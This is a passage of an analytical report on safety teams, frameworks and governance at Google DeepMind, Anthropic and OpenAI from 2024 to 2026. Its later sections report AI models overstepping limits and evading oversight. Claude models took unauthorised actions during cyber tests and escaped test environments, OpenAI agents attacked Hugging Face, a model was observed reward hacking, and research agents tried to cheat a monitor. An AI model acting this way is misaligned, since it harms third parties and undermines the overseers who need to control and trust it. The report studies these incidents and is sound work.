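Version 2, published in February 2025, was more specific about who makes that decision. When a model reached an alert threshold, a warning level set below the critical one, staff had to draw up a response plan. Corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or a Trust and Safety council then reviewed and approved it. If the model had reached a critical level, general release required one of these bodies to accept a safety case, a written argument that the release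 was acceptably safe. On paper, committees of Google executives could withhold approval, while the researchers who ran the tests supplied the evidence but had no veto.

Critics of the first version complained that it contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed, but answered that the science was at an early stage and that what mattered was whether the company did the work. They pointed to the dangerous-capability evaluations it had run on Gemini 1.5. This is a fair defence of the record up to 2024, but it is less reassuring about a future model that fails its tests shortly before an important launch, when a firm commitment would matter most.

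Argon shows how Google handled the thresholds in practice. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from its assessment, the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching three of them:

| Threshold | What it would mean | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Uplift Level 1 | The model could give significant help to people planning high-impact cyber attacks. | Critical |
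| CBRN Uplift Level 1, for biological risks | Its information could help someone cause severe harm. | Critical |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness | It could undermine or evade human oversight. | Tracked |

Google responded by adding safeguards and releasing the model in stages. Classifiers and probes check conversations, other monitors check the model's reasoning, and staff can act against abusive accounts. The company first gave access to selected cybersecurity specialists through its Fairwind programme. The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models and was refining its safeguards with early testers.

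The third threshold also marks a change in Google's argument. In 2025, its researchers based their safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the model's inability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Once the company can no longer rule out the relevant abilities, it has to rely more on the model behaving well and on monitors catching it when it doesn't, both of which are harder to demonstrate than a model's failure on a capability test.

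Mowshowitz thought Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made reasonable practical decisions so far, but noted that none of them would commit to anything. He observed that an overall judgement based on many tests works in a company with a strong safety culture, but not in one that only wants to look safe. Google's executives make that judgement under its thresholds, so outsiders need to see the evidence in time to dispute it.

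### Releases and their safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and published a model card with safety information about three weeks later. Critics complained that the card came after the public release and had too little detail to show what Google had tested. Google said it had tested the model internally and had not published a card at launch because the release was experimental.

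That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a transparency pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The dispute was partly about the meaning of "experimental". Many people could already use the model, and the risk of misuse depends on access, even if the label described how finished the model was.

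The documentation for Argon was much fuller. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages and covers misuse, loss of control and the automation of AI research. It found that AI was taking over some parts of the research process, but found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, about two weeks after the first cybersecurity specialists received access, a delay that is easier to defend when the early users are vetted.

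Mowshowitz approved of the scale of the report but found many of its scores impossible to interpret. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with whichever of two older models let it come out ahead each time. He said this was clearest in the sycophancy results.

Google has also delayed models, but the best-documented delay provides little evidence about the authority of its safety staff. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the company had not prioritized coding ability enough. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) discussed the delay alongside the loss of several leading researchers and growing competition from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those pressures make any further delay more damaging to Google, including one that a safety council might want.

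### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

In April 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 such staff would move out of DeepMind in early September 2026, to the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

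The group, called the AI responsibility team, tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect users psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that members feared losing some of their independence and their access to the work of Gemini's developers. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but the company refused.

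Google answered that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on its models. The Russian-language account *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported Helen King's assurance that the team would keep its access, compute and headcount.

If King's assurance holds, the main change is who the testers report to. They no longer answer to the executive who has to deliver Gemini, which could make it easier for them to object to a launch. But their new managers defend Google to governments and the public, and have their own reasons to dislike alarming results. Access to unfinished models matters more than who manages the team, because testers who see a model late can do little except document its faults. Argon's safety report, published the month after the team left DeepMind, still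 contained detailed chemical and biological assessments, though staff probably did much of that work before the move.

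## Growth of safety work at Anthropic, 2021 to 2026

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with former OpenAI colleagues in 2021 and became its chief executive and president, so its safety researchers did not have to persuade a separate group of leaders. The researchers still needed compute, which Anthropic paid for by selling access to its models. By 2026 the company faced the same conflict between safety research and model releases as its rivals.

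### The main groups

Alignment Science studies whether models do what their developers intend and how to detect when they don't. Its researchers have begun to automate parts of this work. Projects Anthropic published in 2026 include a search for the kinds of questions most likely to make Claude act out of character, and an agent that retrains models to correct safety faults.

The Interpretability team continues the research Chris Olah led at OpenAI. In 2024 it used sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind later mostly set aside, to find millions of patterns in one version of Claude. Many of these patterns matched ideas a person would recognise.

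The Frontier Red Team tests what new models could do if people misused them or if the models acted on their own, particularly in cyber attacks and biology. The Safeguards team runs the classifiers and account enforcement for released models. The classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons are part of stricter protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025.

Anthropic groups its published safety goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy rather than by these divisions, and expects many of the goals to need people from several departments.

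### Recruits, departures and headcount

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, days after leaving OpenAI over its priorities and his team's lack of compute. He led work on supervising advanced models and automating alignment research, as he had on OpenAI's Superalignment team. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on that team's weak-to-strong experiment, also moved to Anthropic.

John Schulman followed in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and do more hands-on research, but left after about six months. In January 2026, Andrea Vallone joined Leike's team from OpenAI, where she had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress. A few weeks later, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness.

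That February, Anthropic also lost Mrinank Sharma, who resigned as head of its Safeguards Research Team. Sharma, first author of the 2023 study of sycophancy, wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people and organisations, including Anthropic, to act on their values. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry. He did not accuse the company of breaking a particular rule, so the letter is weak evidence about any one decision, though many readers took it as a protest.

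Anthropic's own figures cover only parts of its safety work, such as the ten-person Safeguards Research Team. In the May 2025 version of its safety framework, the company estimated that protecting its models from theft would require 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Most of those employees would not be doing alignment research.

Outside counts are also incomplete. According to press reports, Anthropic had about 160 employees in mid-2023 and more than 2,000 in December 2025. The Frontier Red Team reportedly had about 15 members in September 2025, and the Societal Impacts team, which studies how Claude affects its users and society, had nine that December. Together, the two teams made up little more than 1 percent of the company. That figure leaves out Alignment Science, Interpretability and most of Safeguards, so it cannot be compared with Hilton's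 estimate that alignment researchers were a tenth of OpenAI in 2022.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives a named employee a formal role in decisions about training and release. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, this employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approved training and release decisions, reviewed major contracts, checked that safety work had enough resources and interpreted unclear parts of the policy. The officer also received reports of violations and had to tell the board promptly about serious ones.

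A decision about a new, more capable model went through these steps:

1. Staff tested the model and wrote a report arguing that it was well below the policy's danger thresholds.
2. The chief executive and the officer decided together whether the argument was good enough and whether to release the model.
3. If they wanted to go ahead, they sent their decision and the report to the board before release. They also sent it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.
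4. If the argument failed, the company had to apply stricter safeguards. Until it could do so, or find equivalent temporary measures, it had to restrict the model's release. It also had to pause training of any comparable or stronger model until it met the required security standard.

On a plain reading, the officer could block a release by refusing to agree to it. But the policy had no procedure for a disagreement with the chief executive, who would normally outrank the officer. Directors received the decision in advance but had no vote on it. They could presumably still intervene through their ordinary power over the chief executive, but that would be a drastic step in a dispute over one model.

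The officer's independence also depended on who held the job. In 2024, the website AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer, had taken the job. A cofounder is harder to overrule than a middle manager, but as chief science officer Kaplan also had a stake in the research he might need to stop.

Employees could bypass both executives. They could report violations anonymously and take complaints about the officer to a director. Anthropic also promised that no agreement with current or former staff would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements restricted former staff from doing so. Silence from former Anthropic employees is therefore somewhat better evidence that they had no serious complaint than silence from people bound by those OpenAI agreements.

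### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The earlier policy used AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models grew more capable. Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

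| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Restrict release and, if security is inadequate, pause training | No general commitment to pause |
| Protection against theft by hostile states | Part of the company's future commitments | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automation of AI research | A written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with no written case required |
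| Role of the board | Receives release decisions in advance | Must approve the risk assessment in some cases |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Such uncertain evidence did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. Anthropic also thought no company could meet some of the future security requirements alone.

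Its main argument was that if Anthropic paused while competitors continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the same argument but acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", so the company had withdrawn the promise in anticipation of the dilemma.

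In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund at first worried that dropping the pause would make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would face public criticism and perhaps regulation, but it would probably face less trouble for publishing a report in which it called the risk unacceptable and then justified the release. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting requirements. They argued that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation.

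Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it. A footnote to the old promise had allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections, and they had never thought a pause very likely. They also noted that the old system discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have triggered expensive safeguards or stopped work altogether. They preferred an honest statement of the limits to a promise the company would not keep.

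That is a good argument for rewriting the promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to weaken it this much. Previously, the company started from strict requirements and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from more modest ones and adds stronger measures if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Most of the time nobody knows what Anthropic's competitors are doing, and Anthropic then has to do less under the new arrangement than under the old one.

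Version 3.0 removed the research threshold shortly before Anthropic's models might have triggered it. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective. The new threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, is much higher. Anthropic had already addressed the subject publicly in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

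Version 3.0 kept the existing safeguards and added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that the company will grade itself on. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. The board and the Trust must approve a report if the case for proceeding relies partly on marginal risk, meaning the extra danger Anthropic's model adds to what competitors have already created. In that narrow case, the directors have more authority than they did under version 2.2.

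Two later revisions, both in April, addressed some of the criticism but did not restore the promise to pause. In one, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The other let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund had also suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals, which would have made the size of the teams a matter of policy.

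In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic's own system for checking its safeguards had missed this serious lapse for most of a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the disclosure.

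### The pauses and staff transfers of 2026

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's response is useful evidence of how it behaves without a promise to pause.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes how the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Before resuming, it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, state the limits of each exercise in the instructions and monitor the model throughout.

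In the second halt, Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments in which unreleased models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. The pause lasted several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or improve the monitoring.

According to Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a security campaign that began in early April, before the summer's events. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as part of the response to those events. During the campaign, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

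The security campaign is better evidence of commitment than a new team with an impressive name, because Anthropic gave up product work it could have sold. It also shows that a single headcount can mislead. An outsider counting people on security-related work in May would have found about 150 more than in March, but many of them would have returned to their old jobs by July. The campaign also partly served Anthropic's commercial interests, since its models had become valuable targets for thieves.

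Anthropic had also interrupted model development before the disclosures. In February, it discarded three days of training for a model called Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by fooling the training process instead of doing the task. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff flagged faults in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and returned those environments to training only after repairs.

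Anthropic researchers tested the effect of such faults by deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. The experiment supports the company's view that checking training environments prevents serious misbehaviour, but it does not prove that faulty environments caused the incidents.

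By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one the monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had also failed to reveal misalignment this severe. Hiring more reviewers might have reduced the backlog, but it would not have fixed the tests, which were checking for the wrong things.

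The interruptions show that Anthropic would accept some delay without a binding promise. They reveal less about the Responsible Scaling Officer's authority, because the company attributed the April campaign to its security team and did not name who ordered the summer pauses. The summer pauses also came after models had reached outside systems. They do not show that the company would stop a finished, profitable model because of a danger that was still uncertain, the case the old promise was supposed to cover.

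### AI agents as alignment researchers

At OpenAI, Leike had planned to automate most alignment research, and his group at Anthropic has tested parts of that plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, had AI agents work on how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, a problem Leike's OpenAI team posed in 2023. The agents outperformed human researchers. Wen and colleagues argued that a shortage of human researchers was holding the field back.

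A broader study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether agents could find training methods that correct common faults in AI models. They chose ten faults that researchers could already measure with public tests:

| Alignment failure | What the faulty model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
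| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it has privately identified as false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
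| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and five of them worked on each fault in parallel:

1. Other agents surveyed the existing research and wrote a shared summary.
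2. Each of the five proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

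A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result, much like the measure in the weak-to-strong experiment. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests. If a method closed 80, 50 and 20 percent of the gap on three tests, its overall score would be about 43 percent. If it made no progress on one of them, the overall score would be zero, however well it did on the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

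The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven faults, and the researchers then carried it out. For all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

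The comparison favours the agents because they learned from about 150 scored attempts, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. Picking the highest of many slightly random scores also inflates the winning score. For three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero, but the scoring rule disadvantaged anyone who couldn't find out which test their method had failed. Chen and colleagues did not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

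Anthropic's summary can make the agents' lead over people look larger than it was. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent. The first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages the ideas of six people. Anthropic also reported in the summary that the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal, which implies that the best person closed roughly 60 to 70 percent of the gap.

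The researchers also gave some agents a human idea to start from. Thirty runs with such an idea did about as well as 30 without one. This suggests that people added little by proposing methods for these problems, though other people had written the research the agents read and built the tests they used.

Another experiment was closer to Leike's plan of having one system align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had worked to improve scores on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten faults, so the result does not show that a few days of automated work could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

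A monitor found confirmed attempts by agents to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, while others imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported as winners came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warned that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection and that future ones might.

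The work also covered only problems with a clear score. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title sensibly narrowed the claim by dropping "Reliably" and adding "Well-characterized". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such score. They warned that on those tasks, even agents not attempting sabotage could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, which might lead people to release a dangerous model.

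The study makes headcount a less reliable measure of research capacity for problems that have a score. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. A team of ten with plenty of compute could try more methods than a team of a hundred without it.

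People still had to choose the faults, build trustworthy tests and decide whether the results meant anything. More proposed fixes give them more to check. In the spring, the monitors used in Anthropic's review of training environments were already flagging problems faster than staff could judge them.

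## OpenAI moves its remaining safety teams into research, 2024 to 2026

After closing its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024, OpenAI still had three groups with safety in their name or responsibilities. Mission Alignment was new and had only a few members. Safety Systems worked on the models OpenAI was preparing to release, and Preparedness tested whether those models could help cause a catastrophe. By August 2026, OpenAI had broken up Mission Alignment and placed Safety Systems under a research executive. It denied a newspaper report that it had also disbanded Preparedness, but the denial did not name a head for the team.

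### What Mission Alignment did

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving, and chose Joshua Achiam to lead it. Achiam had been researching safety at OpenAI for about seven years. When the AGI Readiness team closed a month later, some of its projects were due to move to Mission Alignment.

Mission Alignment lasted less than a year and a half. In early 2026, OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. OpenAI confirmed the transfers to TechCrunch.

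Press reports disagree about what the mission alignment team did. Platformer wrote that OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted a company description of work to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like alignment research. In July 2026, Gizmodo suggested that the team was the successor to Superalignment.

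Platformer's version fits the other evidence better. OpenAI had alignment researchers elsewhere, first under Schulman and by 2026 under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research with the title head of alignment. Mission Alignment inherited projects from a policy team, and its seven members could hardly have replaced Superalignment's 25 or so. Achiam's next title would better suit someone who explains what AI might do to society than someone who runs experiments on models.

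Some members may still have done technical work, since Achiam was a safety researcher. But the "alignment" in the team's name seems to have referred mainly to the company's mission rather than its models' behaviour. If so, OpenAI lost little research capacity by closing the team. It did lose a senior employee who worked full-time on the mission. Achiam told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving, about five months after he became chief futurist.

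The confusion also affects the popular count of safety teams OpenAI has closed. In *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the Italian news agency Adnkronos listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. It then called Preparedness the third safety team to disappear in two years, which is correct only if Mission Alignment is excluded.

### Safety Systems and the reorganisation of July 2026

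Lilian Weng led Safety Systems until she left OpenAI in late 2024. She later co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with other former OpenAI researchers. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, took over Safety Systems.

Heidecke's job covered several kinds of work that other companies divide between teams. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, listed model alignment, evaluations of dangerous capabilities and rule-based rewards. In rule-based rewards, a program scores a model's answers against written rules, such as refusing dangerous requests without lecturing the user. The scores are used to train the model in the same way as human ratings in RLHF, but people don't have to judge every answer.

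In the second week of July 2026, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. Zeff, a reporter at Wired, obtained a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the safety teams would now report to Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, would become interim head of safety systems.

| Position in the reporting line | Before July 2026 | After the reorganisation |
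|---|---|---|
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain (interim) |
| That person's manager | Not named in Wired's report | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
| The next manager up | Not named in Wired's report | Mark Chen, chief research officer |

The link between Glaese and Chen comes from a newsletter post by aidatumpoint, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. The source is weak, but the link is very likely because Chen runs research and announced Glaese's promotion.

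The gap in the middle column makes it hard to tell how much authority the safety teams lost. If Heidecke had reported directly to Altman, his successor is now two levels further down. But Heidecke may already have reported to a research executive. Stan wrote that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had folded its safety organisation into a structure under a research lead. If he did report to one, the reorganisation mostly changed which research executive was in charge.

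Glaese was already responsible for alignment research, and she now oversees the safety teams as well. If Jain's staff want more time to test a model and Glaese's researchers want to move on to the next one, she has to decide between two groups she is responsible for.

The reasons Chen gave in his memo were that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had shrunk. He wrote that together these changes had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

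The problem he described is real. If safety tests take two weeks and the company releases a model every four months, the tests occupy about an eighth of the cycle, which leaves time to retrain a model that fails. With monthly releases, the same tests take up half the cycle, and the researchers may have started on the next model before they learn what was wrong with the last. Safety staff who work alongside the researchers can look for faults during training, when they are easier to fix.

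Chen told Wired that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". Chen promised influence over these decisions but not a right to refuse a launch. Shorter release cycles make integration useful, but they also give a research executive more reason to cut a slow test short, which makes it riskier to rely on one person's judgement.

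The reporting line changed before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, although some later coverage presented that summer's changes as following the attack. Wired published its article about Chen's memo on 10 July, and the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, so the reorganisation was not a response to the attack or an attempt to deflect blame for it. OpenAI had other warnings, however. In the same week as the memo, it released GPT-5.6 and disclosed that the model showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

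Heidecke was one of several safety leaders to leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams, left in July, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. According to Axios, Wired described the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models as in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

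The company was losing other executives while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, stepped down for health reasons, and its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer also left. One of Axios's sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, though it isn't clear whether the source was including the safety staff. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over products from Simo, and according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), CNBC described him as the company's new second-in-command. By the end of the summer, Jain was new to her post, Glaese had a larger job, and the executive in charge of products was more powerful.

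### The leaders of Preparedness, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to find out whether its most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm and to plan defences. It published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, which is probably why the newsletter Obsolete gives December as the team's start date. The framework covered four subjects: cybersecurity, persuasion, models' ability to act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

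The first head of Preparedness was Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had directed a centre for deployable machine learning. In mid-2024, OpenAI reassigned him to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him.

In April 2025, Obsolete reported that Quiñonero Candela had abruptly stepped down. It had asked OpenAI for comment that day, and shortly afterward the company published the second version of the framework. At most, the enquiry may have affected the hour of publication, because a company cannot rewrite a document like that in an afternoon. Quiñonero Candela had been leading the team the framework governed, and he had already stepped down when the new version was published.

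About ten months later, in February 2026, OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. Altman had written on X that the job was to "prepare for and mitigate" severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Scandinaro still held the title when Heidecke's departure became public in July.

| Head of Preparedness | Period | Next role |
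|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to mid-2024 | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Mid-2024 to spring 2025 | Another role at OpenAI |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026, according to the Financial Times | Work on self-improving AI at OpenAI |

All three heads of Preparedness moved to other work inside OpenAI, whereas both leaders of Superalignment resigned, one of them with a public complaint. Reassignments attract less attention than resignations, and they may only mean that a company is moving good researchers to where it most wants them. But none of the three led Preparedness for much longer than nine months, so the team repeatedly had a new head who had to learn how the tests worked and which executives would listen.

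### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Scandinaro would stay at OpenAI and study the implications of AI systems that can improve themselves.

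An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, telling two of the outlets that had repeated it, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

On 18 August, The Next Web added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same denial.

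The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest:

| Question | Financial Times, as other outlets relayed it | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Preparedness team still exist? | No, it ended in late July | Yes |
| Who handles cyber and biological risks? | Senior staff in existing teams, with the subjects divided between them | Separate research leaders |
| Who handles AI self-improvement? | Scandinaro is working on its implications | A separate research leader, not named |
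| Who is in charge of all these subjects? | No central team | Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" |
| Who is the head of Preparedness? | Nobody, since Scandinaro has moved | Not mentioned |

Both sides therefore agree that several people now divide the work by subject, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. A group whose members have different leads could still share meetings, staff and a budget, and OpenAI could reasonably keep calling it Preparedness. Or Preparedness might now be only a name for work that three other teams do.

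OpenAI could settle the question by naming the team's head and members. The best evidence for the Financial Times account is that OpenAI's statement did not mention a head. The company had hired one from a competitor only six months earlier, and a spokesperson who wanted to show that the team was intact would have had an obvious reason to mention its leader. But OpenAI's denial was explicit and on the record, while readers cannot check the newspaper's sources.

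OpenAI most likely absorbed Preparedness into Jain's organisation without formally abolishing it. Heidecke's job had included preparedness evaluations, so the team was probably close to Safety Systems already. That would make both accounts partly true and explain why, according to The Next Web, nobody appeared to have lost a job.

OpenAI continued to test its models for catastrophic risks. In September 2026, it rated its new model Astra "Critical" for cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, the first time it had given any model that rating. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. This shows that executives still acted on test results, but it is weaker evidence that the new arrangement works as well as the old one. OpenAI had already warned of the danger in early August, days after the reported closure, so much of the testing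 probably took place while Scandinaro was still in charge.

A model that can both find security flaws and improve itself may be more dangerous than separate assessments of each skill would suggest. Combining the assessments was the main job of the head of preparedness. With the work now divided by subject, that task falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety organisation. The division may matter little if the three research leaders work closely together, but OpenAI has described only their separate responsibilities.

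Persuasion, one of the framework's original subjects, is also missing from OpenAI's list of research leaders. The company had already stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework in 2025, so the reorganisation did not cause the omission.

### Staff, compute and changes since August 2026

The best recent figure for OpenAI's safety staff is still about 200 people, from Kolter's testimony in May 2026. It doesn't show how many do alignment research, and it predates the summer's departures and the new reporting line. In its August 2026 statement, OpenAI named the subjects its safety leaders covered but did not say how many people worked for them.

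The reorganisation also makes safety compute harder to measure. OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge was already hard to check after the company widened it to cover every kind of safety work. Now that one executive runs both research and safety, an experiment can plausibly be counted as either.

OpenAI lost more of its safety staff in October 2026, when it dismissed two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a programme manager, Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently.

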